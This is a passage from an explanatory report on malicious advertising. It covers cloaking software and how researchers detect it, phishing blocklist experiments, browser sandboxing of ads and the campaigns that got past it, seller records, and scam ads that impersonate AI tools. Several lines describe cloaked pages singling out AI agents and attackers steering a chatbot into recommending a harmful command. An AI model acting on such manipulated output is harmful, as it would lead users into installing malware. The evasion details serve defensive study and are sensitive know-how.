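By 2016, attackers could buy ready-made cloaking software. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, mostly at Google, obtained the ten packages discussed most on underground forums, which cost from $167 to $13,188. The packages sorted visitors by declared name, network address, browser traits and behaviour.

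A crawler's declared name is the easiest to check. A crawler that isn't disguised gives its name in its User-Agent string, and all the packages looked for such names.

A network address is harder to disguise, because outsiders can work out which addresses belong to large organisations. One service charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engine crawlers, which it updated twice a day. Its customers could also report every visitor's address to a central server, which helped the service find new crawlers. A separate list covered more than 51 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations, including cloud hosts, universities and 30 security companies.

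Browser traits include whether the visiting software runs scripts and whether it appears to be on a phone. Behaviour includes how visitors arrived, whether they click on anything and whether they have been there before. A crawler that collects addresses now and opens them hours later doesn't behave like a customer. A cloaking site can use the same signals to recognise an AI agent that announces its name or runs no scripts.

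None of these signals proves that a visitor is a reviewer, since an ordinary person may also browse through a cloud network or turn scripts off. But the attacker has reason to treat doubtful visitors as reviewers, because turning away a few potential victims does little harm to the campaign, while showing the scam to one reviewer may end it.

### Lawsuits and warning letters

In April 2020, Facebook sued Basant Gajjar, who sold cloaking software and services under the name LeadCloak. Romero (2020) wrote in Facebook's announcement of the suit, *Addressing Deceptive Advertising Practices*, that the software also targeted Google, Shopify and other companies. In its complaint, Facebook quoted LeadCloak's website, which promoted a "powerful cloaker" for use on various ad networks.

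MediaPost's *Facebook Sues Software Developer For Allegedly Circumventing Ad Review Filters* reports Facebook's allegation that LeadCloak hid the landing pages of "hundreds" of ads, on subjects including COVID-19, pharmaceuticals and cryptocurrency. Law Street Media's *Facebook, Instagram Sue Over “Ad-Cloaking”* reports that the suit was for breach of contract and covered conduct since May 2016. If the allegations are true, LeadCloak had been helping advertisers evade review for almost four years before Facebook sued.

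In February 2026, Meta sued a Vietnam-based advertiser that had used cloaking in a subscription fraud. It also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight marketing consultants who advertised ways around its enforcement systems (Meta, 2026). The consultants offered to restore banned accounts and rented out access to trusted ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker has reason to use both cloaking and a rented account, because they evade different controls. Cloaking hides the landing page, and the rented account gives an unknown buyer somebody else's clean record.

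### Comparing what different visitors receive

The main countermeasure is to fetch the same page under several identities and compare the copies. Invernizzi and colleagues used 11 identities, each pairing a client (desktop Chrome, Chrome imitating an Android phone, or a simple fetcher that ran no scripts) with a type of connection (Google's own network, a cloud data centre, mobile carriers or the researchers' homes). Four of the eight Chrome identities reached the page by clicking a link on a search page, and all eight clicked on something after the page loaded.

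Copies of an honest page also differ. A news site publishes a new headline, the ads change, or a shop adapts its layout to a phone, so a rule that flagged every difference would wrongly flag much of the web. The system therefore fetched each page three times under each identity to measure how much the page varied when the visitor stayed the same, then checked whether it varied more between identities. It compared text, page structure, images, screenshots, network requests and topics, and used a classifier trained on labelled examples to identify which differences indicated deception.

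The classifier was right on 95.5% of 94,946 labelled pages. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate pages and missed 18.0% of those labelled as cloaked. The true miss rate was probably lower, because many of the shops labelled as cloaked turned out not to cloak. Some false alarms came from sites that changed between visits or failed to load completely. Others arose because Cloudflare's protection against automated traffic showed some of the crawlers a "checking your browser" page instead of the legitimate site's content.

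The researchers then ran the classifier on unlabeled pages, and it flagged cloaking behind 4.9% of 20,506 ads and 11.7% of search results. The 4.9% figure does not describe Google's ads in general, because the sample consisted of ads aimed at mobile users and tied to high-risk keywords, such as weight-loss products and popular apps. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest ads, as it had in the test, around 175 of the roughly 1,000 flagged ads were false alarms. The study also does not show that Google failed to catch the rest, because the researchers did not follow what happened to the ads afterwards.

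Nearly half of the cloaked ads checked whether the visitor's software ran JavaScript. About 21% checked for Google's name or addresses, and 18% waited for a click. Around 61% changed the page's content without sending the visitor to another URL. A detector such as MadTracer, which studies the chain of URLs that leads to a page, could easily miss these.

### Experiments with phishing pages

Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords and personal details. Browsers warn users about the ones on their blocklists, and the blocklist operators send crawlers to inspect suspicious addresses. A phishing site therefore has the same reason to cloak as a dishonest advertiser.

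In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) tested the blocklists by building 2,380 phishing sites. The sites were harmless imitations of PayPal, made with the company's permission and placed on new domains. Each used one of six filters modelled on real phishing software. The control filter admitted everyone, while others admitted only phones, only visitors from certain countries or only browsers that ran JavaScript. The researchers reported the sites to anti-phishing organisations and tracked when browsers began to block them. *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by co-author Doupé, gives the results of the main experiment, which used 1,980 sites in July 2018.

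| | Without cloaking | With cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that crawlers reached successfully | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Sites that any browser blocked | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time before blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking roughly halved a site's chance of being blocked and nearly doubled the delay before blocking. But browsers failed to block half of the uncloaked sites, even though crawlers had reached almost all of them. Getting the true page to a reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that the site will be blocked.

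No browser blocked any of the sites that admitted only phones, probably because the crawlers did not look like phones. Phone users had even less protection because the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not show blocklist warnings properly at the time. The blocklist operators fixed much of this after Oest and colleagues told them about it. *PhishTime*, a follow-up by Oest, Safaei and colleagues, found that blocking was still slow, taking 55 minutes on average for simple phishing sites and up to 2 hours 58 minutes for sites that used evasion.

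These filters mostly ran on the server, which selected what to send. Other sites send every visitor the same code, which selects what to display once it runs in the browser. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) examined 112,005 reported phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 for this kind of cloaking. Its software forced each script down every possible path, whatever conditions the script set, and compared screenshots of the results. A reviewer using this method doesn't have to pass for a customer, but the method reveals only what is in the code the server has sent.

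The researchers found such cloaking on 35,067 sites, and the share of sites using it rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which companies the phishers imitated. The sample left out any site that had escaped detection. In more than half of the cases, the script waited for the visitor to do something, such as move the mouse or click a button.

To test blocklists against cloaking, Zhang and colleagues built 150 sites. Fifty waited for the mouse to move, 50 showed a fake CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from machines), and 50 asked for permission to send notifications. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of them. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21 of the CAPTCHA sites, but only because Microsoft's filter, which had not got past the CAPTCHA, mistook their disguised code for malware.

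The researchers then asked people to visit three harmless pages that hid a short text in the same ways. Of the 879 whose answers they could use, all saw the text that appeared when the mouse moved, and 97.7% got past the fake CAPTCHA. Only 42.6% saw the text behind the notification request, mostly because the others refused permission. An attacker using either of the first two methods could therefore keep out nearly every crawler and lose almost no victims.

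Zhang and colleagues concluded that crawlers must move the mouse, click buttons and support the same browser features as the people they protect. Google's security team had earlier run its scanners in ways that mimicked ordinary users because more malicious sites were hiding from known network addresses, two of its members wrote in a blog post quoted in Dark Reading's *Google Report*. A reviewer that resembles a customer in only one respect, such as the browser, can still be detected by its network address or its failure to interact with the page.

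### How many reviews are enough

As an invented example, suppose an ad network reviews a landing page ten times, and the cloaker recognises each reviewer with probability 0.95. The cloaker has to recognise all ten, because a single mistake reveals the scam. If the reviews are independent, the chance of this is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If better disguises reduce the probability of recognising each reviewer to 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

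This calculation holds only if the cloaker's chances of recognising each reviewer are independent. Suppose instead that all ten reviews come from the same range of network addresses, and there is a 50% chance that the cloaker has this range on its list. If it does, it recognises every review; otherwise, the first review exposes it. The cloaker now passes half the time, however many reviews come from that range.

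| Chance of recognising one review | Passes ten independent reviews | Passes ten reviews that share the deciding trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% |

Real reviews fall between the last two columns, and evidence from the cloaking packages suggests they are often closer to the right-hand one. The large address list covered entire networks, so switching addresses within the same network would not have helped. Two of the packages also showed the harmless page to anyone who returned within 24 hours, so a reviewer who came back from the same address to double-check would have wrongly confirmed that the page was harmless.

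An extra review helps most when it differs from the earlier ones in the traits a cloaker checks. Invernizzi and colleagues removed the visitor identities in their system one at a time. With only a mobile browser, a desktop browser and Google's crawler left, false alarms stayed fairly rare, but the system missed about twice as many cloaked pages as it did with the full set.

The attacker can also respond by admitting fewer visitors. A site that lets in only phones on home or mobile networks in one country will block more reviewers, but it will also turn away real customers. Better disguises for reviewers can therefore reduce an attacker's income even when they don't expose the scam.

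### The person who clicked through

A reviewer can use the pages that real customers receive instead of imitating customers. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed attaching a digest, a short summary computed from the page the reviewer saw, to each ad's link. When someone clicks, the browser computes a digest of the page that arrives and warns the user if the two differ too much. In another version, the browser anonymously sends its digest to the ad network, which fetches the page again and withdraws the ad if the mismatch persists. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) describes a similar detector that works from users' browsers and covers search results and search ads.

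These schemes remove the need for a convincing disguise, but they have weaknesses. A page that changes often produces false warnings when the reviewer's copy is out of date. An attacker can keep the difference small, for instance by adding one button. If browsers report to the ad network, dishonest users can send false digests to get a competitor's ad removed, and a digest of a page behind a login must not reveal private information.

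Even without such software, cloaking aimed at people always had a witness, because the attacker had to show somebody the scam to make money, and that person could complain. PPC Land reports that Meta's new detection tools also speed up its response when users report an ad. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*, Meta has said it removed more than 159 million scam ads in a year, 92% of them before anyone had reported them, which means close to 13 million came down only after a report. Meta gave the figures in response to a lawsuit, and they leave out scam ads it never removed.

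People who clicked on a cloaked ad were not always good witnesses. Some did not realise that they had been cheated. A person who went back to the page to collect evidence might find the harmless version, because some cloakers showed each visitor the scam only once. The owner of a hacked site could open it directly and see nothing unusual. Still, the person who clicked had seen the page that the reviewer missed. If a page shows its harmful version only to an AI agent, there may be no human witness.

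## 2009 to 2026: limits in the browser and public records of sellers

Swapped ads and cloaking can defeat review, so browser makers and the ad industry also use controls designed on the assumption that some bad ads will get through. Browsers limit what an ad can do once it has loaded, and public files identify the sellers and buyers of ad space.

### Separating the ad from the page

An ad that runs directly in the publisher's page can read what someone types into a form, change the article or cover the screen. It is safer to put the ad in a frame, a small web page inside the larger one. If the frame's content comes from a different origin (roughly, a different site), the browser stops it from reading or changing the page around it.

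Publishers had a commercial reason to avoid putting ads in ordinary frames. IAB's *SafeFrame Version 1.01* (2013) explains that an ad in such a frame could not expand over the page or collect the data needed to measure its effect, so the space was worth less. Some publishers instead used a "friendly" frame, served from their own site, which supported elaborate ads but did not isolate them from the page.

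SafeFrame was a compromise between these options. The IAB, an American trade body for online advertising, released it in March 2013. The publisher loads the ad in a frame from a second domain it has set up, so the browser keeps the ad separate from the page. The ad can still send the page certain messages, such as those requesting more room or information about how much of the ad is visible. The publisher's code controls what the ad may do and what data it receives.

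In its announcement, the IAB (2013) promoted SafeFrame mainly as a way to measure whether people had a chance to see an ad. The specification offers only "a minimal layer of security" and does not cover checking the ad's content, so a SafeFrame will display a fake virus warning like any other ad.

The standard was also updated slowly, and its 2014 version was still the latest when IAB Tech Lab (2020), the IAB's technical arm, published a draft of version 2.0. IAB Tech Lab's *Secure HTML Ad Rich-media Container (SHARC) Improves Managing Ad Interactions* (2022) announced another secure container, which works in mobile apps as well as on websites.

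### A forced redirect, step by step

Even a frame from another origin kept one power over the page around it: it could tell the browser to replace the whole page with a different one. Honest ads use this power when someone clicks on them, and some login and payment services also rely on it. Suppose that an ad for a fake gift-card prize wins an auction on a news site:

1. The news page loads the ad into a frame, and the ad's script starts without any action by the reader.
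2. The script checks whether the visitor looks like a suitable target, such as a phone user in a certain country.
3. The script orders the browser to replace the news page with the prize scam.
4. The browser obeys or refuses, depending on how the publisher has placed the ad.

| Where the ad runs | Can it read or change the news page? | Can it redirect the reader without a click? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the page, or in a friendly frame | Yes | Yes |
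| In a frame from another origin, with no further limits | No | Yes in older browsers; in Chrome since version 68, only if the reader has already interacted with the frame |
| In a sandboxed frame with the click rule | No | No |
| In a sandboxed frame that forbids all redirects | No | No, but an honest ad can't replace the page after a click either |

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that a publisher can add to a frame. By default it forbids scripts, pop-ups and redirects, among other things, but the publisher can restore each permission separately, as the browser project WebKit demonstrates on a test page. Until 2017, the permission to redirect was all or nothing. Schechter (2017) explained in *Intent to implement and ship*, a proposal to Chrome's developers, that this kept publishers from sandboxing ads more widely. Forbidding redirects broke clicks on many ads, while allowing them let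 malicious ads redirect people at will.

Chrome's developers added a permission that lets a sandboxed frame redirect the page only while the browser is processing a click or similar action. Lu (2017) announced in *Intent to Ship* that it would arrive in Chrome 58 that April. Publishers had to choose the setting, so it broke no existing sites, but it protected nobody until a publisher or ad company used it. Nicol (2018) reported that January, in *Supporting allow-top-navigation-by-user-activation to iframe sandbox*, that it worked in Chrome and Opera but not yet in Safari.

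A broader rule needed no action by publishers. If a third-party frame tries to redirect the page and the reader hasn't interacted with that frame, Chrome keeps the reader on the page and shows a notice. Chrome's developers postponed the rule in January 2017 because it broke a number of login and payment sites. That November, the Chromium Blog (2017) announced it for all third-party frames, and the team later scheduled it for Chrome 68. The rule is looser than the sandbox permission because a single earlier tap inside the frame satisfies it. Some frames could also get around it by granting themselves permission to redirect. Chromium's *Stop frames from allowing themselves to navigate top without gesture* describes a later fix for this.

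Both rules treat a click as a sign that the person wants to leave the page. That assumption is weaker when an AI agent does the clicking, and people can also click without meaning to. The Chromium Blog described links disguised as play buttons and invisible layers that catch every click on a page. From January 2018, if a site used such tricks and left the problem unfixed for 30 days, Chrome's pop-up blocker stopped it from opening new windows.

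### The end of Flash

Flash had let attackers get around the browser's limits because it ran in a plug-in, an extra program whose security flaws an ad could exploit. Schechter pointed out that a sandboxed frame can block plug-ins from loading, which would have stopped these attacks, but most publishers could not sandbox ads without breaking the ads' links.

The industry eventually dropped Flash. Google stopped running Flash display ads in January 2017, and Adobe, which made Flash, supported it until the end of 2020. By then the IAB had published guides to help designers move to HTML5, the web's own format, which needs no plug-in. Removing Flash protected every visitor, human or automated, from a whole class of attack without anyone having to recognise a bad ad. Attackers could still look for flaws in the browser or deceive the reader.

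### How many ads are isolated

These limits protect readers only where publishers and ad companies apply them. In April 2019, 35% of ads ran in sandboxed frames from another origin, according to Confiant's *Massive eGobbler Malvertising Campaign Leverages Chrome Vulnerability To Target iOS Users*. Confiant, which sells protection against malicious ads, based the figure on its own data. Google served a large majority of the sandboxed ads, so the practice depended heavily on one company's choices.

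Google's advertising system for publishers still uses SafeFrame by default for many types of ad. Google's *Understanding SafeFrame and managing your settings* says that competing systems do not, and that the frame prevents forced redirects, changes to the page, and access to cookies and form data. But the document also introduces controls for turning SafeFrame off, which publishers may want to do because unrestricted ads can take over the whole page, load faster and supply more measurements, all of which can raise revenue.

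One of the new settings, on by default, turns SafeFrame off if a meaningful share of the publisher's header bidding ads already run in friendly frames. (In header bidding, a publisher offers the same ad view to several exchanges at once.) A publisher that runs some sellers' ads without isolation may therefore lose isolation for ads served through Google too, unless it changes the setting. Google warns that without SafeFrame it is much less able to detect and block harmful behaviour by ads, and that the publisher has more responsibility for checking where ads come from.

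### eGobbler and ScamClub: finding a way around the click rule

On 6 April 2019, the group known as eGobbler began a six-day campaign against iPhone and iPad users. It ran eight sets of ads with more than 30 fake creatives, all through a single ad-buying platform. Confiant estimated that the ads reached more than 500 million user sessions.

Confiant tested the ads' code on more than two dozen real and simulated devices, with and without a sandbox. The code tried to open a pop-up, which browsers normally allow only after a click. Only Chrome on Apple's mobile devices consistently failed to block it. The sandbox settings in most of Google's ad products did not stop the pop-up, because they permitted pop-ups so that legitimate ads could open in a new tab, and relied on the browser to check for the click. According to E-Commerce Times' *eGobbler Malvertising Attack Infects More Than a Billion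 Ads*, the pop-up appeared when someone tapped on the page outside the ad.

Google fixed the flaw in June, but by August the group was exploiting another, which let an ad redirect the page when the reader pressed any key. It mostly affected desktop computers. Which? reported 1.16 billion hijacked ad views. That figure matches Confiant's count of affected ads between 1 August and 23 September, but many of those ads would not have redirected anyone, because the reader didn't press a key or used a browser without the flaw.

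ScamClub, another group, sent people to fake prize pages. It flooded ad networks with crude ads, expecting them to block most, and profited from the few that got through. In June 2020, Confiant noticed that the ads also waited for a certain kind of message from the surrounding page. Confiant's *Malvertiser “ScamClub” Bypasses Iframe Sandboxing With postMessage() Shenanigans [CVE-2021–1801]* explains that the ads were exploiting a bug in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Many sites send messages between their parts when someone clicks, and the bug let an ad that received such a message redirect the page as though the person had clicked on the ad.

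ScamClub couldn't control which sites sent such messages, but it didn't need to because it delivered more than 50 million malicious ads over 90 days, with up to 16 million in a single day. At that peak, raising the success rate by one percentage point would redirect another 160,000 views.

In all three cases the browser mistook an action elsewhere for a click on the ad. The weakness was foreseeable, because developers discussing Lu's proposal in 2017 had worried that browsers did not agree on what counted as a user's action. According to Confiant, the flaws let ads send people away from the publisher's page but not read its contents, so the barrier between origins held even where the click rule failed.

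How long people remained exposed depended on the browser makers. Confiant's accounts and E-Commerce Times give these dates, along with those for another group, Yosec, from Confiant's *Malvertising Threat Actor “Yosec” Exploits Browser Bugs To Push Malware (CVE-2021–1765, CVE-2021–30533)*:

| Attack | Confiant reported the flaw | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGobbler, pop-ups | 11 April 2019 | Chrome for iOS, 4 June 2019 | 54 |
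| eGobbler, key presses | 7 August 2019 | Chrome, 9 August 2019 | 2 |
| | | iOS, 19 September 2019 | 43 |
| ScamClub | 23 June 2020 | WebKit's code, 2 December 2020 | 162 |
| Yosec | 4 November 2020 | WebKit, 22 January 2021 | 79 |
| | | Chrome, 1 March 2021 | 117 |

The ScamClub fix took even longer to reach the public, in a security update Apple published on 1 February 2021. Confiant also notes that every browser release adds features, each of which may open another way out of the sandbox. Browser makers have continued to tighten the limits. For example, Sonzogni (2022) proposed in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome stop sandboxed frames from opening other applications.

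These campaigns suggest that isolation had some effect. A group that could redirect people freely would have little reason to hunt for browser flaws, and most browsers in the April 2019 test blocked the pop-up. But attackers often didn't need a flaw. Confiant's Eliya Stein told E-Commerce Times that ordinary forced redirects still succeeded often enough where a publisher had not sandboxed the ad, which was still common.

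### Public records of who is selling

The ad industry's public files began as a defence against domain spoofing, a different fraud in which the advertiser is the victim. The seller offers ad views on an obscure or fake site but labels them as views on a famous one. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, by Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, describes this fraud as a by-product of automated auctions, where buyers bid on pages they have not seen. IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt in May 2017 to stop domain spoofing.

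An ads.txt file sits at a fixed address on the publisher's site. IAB's *Ads.txt Overview* (2017) describes a file with one line for each authorised seller, naming the exchange and the seller's account there. Suppose a bid request offers space on a newspaper's site through account 4711 at a certain exchange. The buyer's software looks for that exchange and account in the newspaper's file. If no line lists both, the offer is probably counterfeit and the buyer can decline it.

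The file doesn't show who owns account 4711. The exchange publishes that information in sellers.json, which lists the publishers and intermediaries it works with, their domains and their account numbers. Google's *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json* explains that buyers can use the list to tell a direct seller from a reseller. A buyer can then check each seller recorded in the bid request against the two files.

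Publishers wanted similar information about buyers. When a malicious ad appeared, a publisher had to ask each company in the chain where the ad had come from, which Index Exchange's *Combatting Malvertising with Buyers.json and DemandChain* calls a "goose chase". IAB Tech Lab therefore proposed buyers.json, in which an advertising system lists the buyers it represents, and the DemandChain Object, which records every firm involved in buying a particular ad view. PR Newswire's *AdTech Industry Unites In Support Of buyers.json* reports that 20 of the largest publishing platforms and exchanges met to discuss the idea, and that others could sign a petition supporting it.

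| Record | Who provides it | Who checks it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | Publisher | Buyer | An unauthorised seller of the publisher's space |
| sellers.json | Exchange or other seller | Buyer | A hidden reseller or a false identity |
| buyers.json and DemandChain Object | Buying systems | Publisher or exchange | One buyer behind bad ads from several sources |

Only the buyer records are aimed at malvertising. According to IAB Europe, they should help publishers recognise a problematic buyer who appears through several channels. A publisher could then block that buyer everywhere instead of removing one ad at a time.

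But even a complete set of records doesn't show whether a creative is safe. The fake Vonage campaign would have passed an ads.txt check, because The New York Times sold the space itself. The files also can't help when the party meant to check them is dishonest. In the Master134 case, the buyers of the hijacked traffic were criminals with no reason to turn it down. Buyer records would have listed the fake companies of August 2015 under the identities they had borrowed. Such records make it easier to trace an attack and stop it from recurring, but only after someone has noticed it.

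### Adoption and effect

Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly. *State of Ads.txt Adoption* (2017) examined the 10,000 most popular websites, excluding pornography and sites owned by Google, Amazon and Facebook. Of the 1,930 that sold advertising, 248 (12.8%) had the file. Less than six weeks later, on 1 November, the share had risen to 44%. The author thought Google was the main reason.

Olejnik, in *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures*, found the file on just over 18.1% of the 100,000 most popular sites, after a 178-fold increase during the study. This figure is lower than the 44% but consistent with it, because Olejnik's total includes sites that sell no ads and don't need the file. By March 2020, the analytics firm Pixalate (2020) had counted more than 1.2 million domains that had adopted the file.

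These counts show how many sites published a file, but not whether its contents were true or whether buyers used it. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) notes that ads.txt works only if everyone involved respects it. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) considers the whole set of seller records. It cites earlier research that found relatively low adoption and serious misrepresentation, and concludes that without enforcement the records cannot prevent this kind of fraud by themselves.

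*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) examines a form of abuse called pooling, in which several websites sell their ad space through a shared account. A buyer may find an authorised seller in the files and still not know which site it is paying. A misinformation site can therefore earn money from advertisers who would refuse to deal with it directly.

Certification checks companies rather than individual transactions. American trade associations for advertisers, agencies and online media founded the Trustworthy Accountability Group, which runs a programme called Certified Against Malware. Participating companies commit to scan ads for malware and follow set procedures when they find it. A certificate gives a publisher some reason to prefer one exchange over another, and can reward firms for work the auction does not pay for. But it only describes a company's procedures,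 and a certified company's scanner can still receive the harmless version of a cloaked page.

### SourTrade: malware assembled in the browser

Isolation restricts only the ad inside its frame. When someone clicks, the landing page opens with all the ordinary abilities of a website. SourTrade, a campaign that Confiant described on 23 July 2026, used those abilities and needed no browser flaw.

Its ads had been running since late 2024, in 25 languages and 12 countries, according to PPC Land (2026). They imitated the trading site TradingView, the cryptocurrency network Solana and the cryptocurrency exchange Luno. The cloaked landing page showed likely victims a copy of the brand's site with a program to download.

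Confiant's *SourTrade* describes how the page then asked its server for instructions for assembling a program instead of a finished one. The victim's browser followed them by downloading a clean copy of Bun, a legitimate tool for running JavaScript, from a second site. It combined parts of Bun with the attackers' code and a long run of random-looking data generated on the victim's computer. It then presented the result as an ordinary download from the landing page.

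Antivirus products often recognise malware by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. SourTrade's random-looking data changed with each session, so each victim could receive a file with a new fingerprint. A company watching its network would see only the clean copy of Bun arriving as a program. Windows also labels downloaded files with their source, but in the version Confiant analysed, the label listed only the landing page and not the second site.

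According to Confiant, other kinds of attack had already assembled malware in the browser, but SourTrade was new in doing so at scale through advertising. The landing pages contained code for measuring the results of ads on Google, Meta and X, which suggests that the group may have bought ads on all three. Confiant doesn't say how many computers were infected, so its report is better evidence of how the method works than of how much damage it did.

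Neither SafeFrame nor the click rule would have stopped SourTrade, because the visitor chose to click on the ad and the page did not need to interfere with the publisher's site. Seller records would not have revealed the attack if the ads ran on genuine sites through authorised sellers. A reviewer would have had to get past the cloaking and let the page run until it had built the file, because the program it fetched along the way was clean.

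## 2017 to 2026: scam ads, advertiser verification and the platforms' incentives

SourTrade needed its victims to click on an ad and open a download. The end of Flash and browsers' limits on redirects made it harder for an ad to attack a device without any action by the user, but they had no effect on ads that persuade people to type in a password, run a command or send money.

### Search ads that impersonate software makers

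Someone who searches for a program by name usually wants to install it or log in. An attacker who buys the ad above the search results therefore reaches people who already intend to do roughly what the attacker wants.

*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Huntress uncovered in September 2026. The attackers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can set up with their own instructions, and made it look like the real service. A sponsored Google result for "chatgpt" led people to it. The GPT displayed a message that the main site had limited availability, with a link to a backup site. There, a fake Cloudflare CAPTCHA asked visitors to paste a command into their computer to prove they were human. The command led to an installer that used a genuine Canon program to load malware, which could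 record from the microphone and camera and copy files. Huntress counted at least 40 infections. The custom GPT was offline by 25 September, but Huntress soon found another from the same campaign.

These ads ran on Google Search, not inside ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* also describes them as sponsored Google ads, but it credits the discovery to another company, Island. Island's researchers did report a different operation a few days later, in which fake websites offered tools for advertising on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026), researchers think victims reached those sites through fake invitation emails.

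The custom GPT ran on ChatGPT's own website, so a careful reader who checked the address would have found it genuine, and so would an ad reviewer who checked only the domain. The harmful page was one link further on. Other attackers have borrowed trusted addresses in similar ways:

- Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* describes attackers who steered a chatbot into recommending a harmful command, made the conversation public and paid to promote it on Google.
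- In a case from Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a sponsored result for people seeking Claude on a Mac opened a shared Claude conversation that posed as a guide from Apple Support.
- Rijo (2026), in *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console*, reports on a Google ad that led to a copy of Google's own login page for cloud customers. The copy sat on Google's website-building service and passed the logins to a domain registered two months earlier.

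The first two tricks work partly because installing AI tools often involves pasting commands. In May 2026, the firm Push Security found a campaign that advertised a fake ChatGPT desktop app on Google. The firm argues that many new users can't tell a legitimate command from a malicious one, according to Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*.

### Investment scams

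Investment scams take longer and can cost each victim far more. US prosecutors described one such case in March 2025, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints Reuters' reports on Meta. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led victims into WhatsApp groups, where people in China posed as American investment advisers and persuaded the victims to buy a Chinese stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds.

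An ad reviewer would have seen only the invitation, because the deception took place later, in private chats. The advertising system can also help a scammer find suitable victims. According to internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system selects ads to match a user's apparent interests.

### What advertiser verification checks

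Even if an ad looks harmless and the fraud happens elsewhere, the ad network can still check who is paying. Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before or while its ads run. In the strictest form, every advertiser must pass this check before the platform accepts any ads. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually move to this system, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Google requires legal documents showing the advertiser's name and location, according to 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that 98% of the ads seen in Australia in 2025 came from verified advertisers.

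Meta asked most advertisers for less. When Reuters published its reports in late 2025, buying most kinds of ads on Facebook or Instagram required only a user account, which could be opened with a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. Meta had required an identity document and a confirmed US address for American political ads since 2018. It also verified advertisers where the law required it and offered verification to some large ones. According to its documents, verified advertisers brought in 55% of its 2024 advertising revenue. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, later put the share at 70%.

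Verification mainly makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return. Instead of simply opening another account under a new name, the advertiser needs a new identity that will pass the check. Verification also gives the platform or the police a name to pursue.

Meta's own tests are the best available evidence of how verification affects scam ads. When Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, scam ads there immediately fell by as much as 29%. In another internal analysis, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Dishonest advertisers are more likely to avoid verification, so that comparison doesn't prove that verification halves the problem. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside other tools with more impact.

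### Stolen and rented accounts

Advertiser verification applies to an account, which someone other than the verified advertiser may be using. 404 Media reported on a sponsored Google result that led to a copy of the installation guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The copy contained a command that downloaded software from a site linked to password-stealing malware. Google listed the advertiser as a verified company in Bulgaria. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers were able to advertise under that name. They could have stolen the account, rented it or passed verification with false papers. Google removed the ad and suspended the account after a reader reported it.

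The fake advertising tools that Island investigated show how attackers can steal such accounts, along with any verified status they have. Each site invited visitors to connect their Google, Meta or TikTok advertising account. The button opened what looked like a new browser window showing Google's real address, but the window was an imitation drawn inside the attackers' page. The Hacker News explains that a human operator watched each victim, tried the password on the real site at once and chose which security code to ask for next. Login codes sent by text message gave no protection, because victims typed them in for the attacker.

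Renting an advertising account is simpler. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies. These accounts have special protection, so an ad flagged by Meta's automated systems stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested this system by telling three smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned ads. All three accepted him for a commission and a signup fee of $30 or less, payable in cryptocurrency. His ads asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. More than 20,000 people saw them, and over three dozen got in touch. Horwitz told them that he was a journalist and that such returns were too good to be true.

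Meta had listed some of these agencies in a public directory of trusted partners. It deleted the directory shortly before Reuters published the story and said it was reviewing the programme. The rented accounts could not advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, which suggests that strict verification rules limit even the trade in rented accounts.

Attackers can also fake the evidence. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that advertisers used AI to generate false documents. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, gave a headquarters address that Reuters visited and found did not exist. Meta had found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules on deception, and at first responded by charging Tengze more. Like the attackers who posed as established businesses in 2015, such an advertiser can pass a check of names and paperwork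 if nobody follows up.

### What counts of blocked ads can't show

Platforms usually report their success in terms of what they have caught. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives these figures for the year:

| Google's enforcement in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | more than 8.3 billion |
| Ads restricted | more than 4.8 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | more than 24.9 million |
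| Ads removed under the policies most closely linked to scams | more than 602 million |
| Accounts suspended for scam-related activity | more than 4 million |

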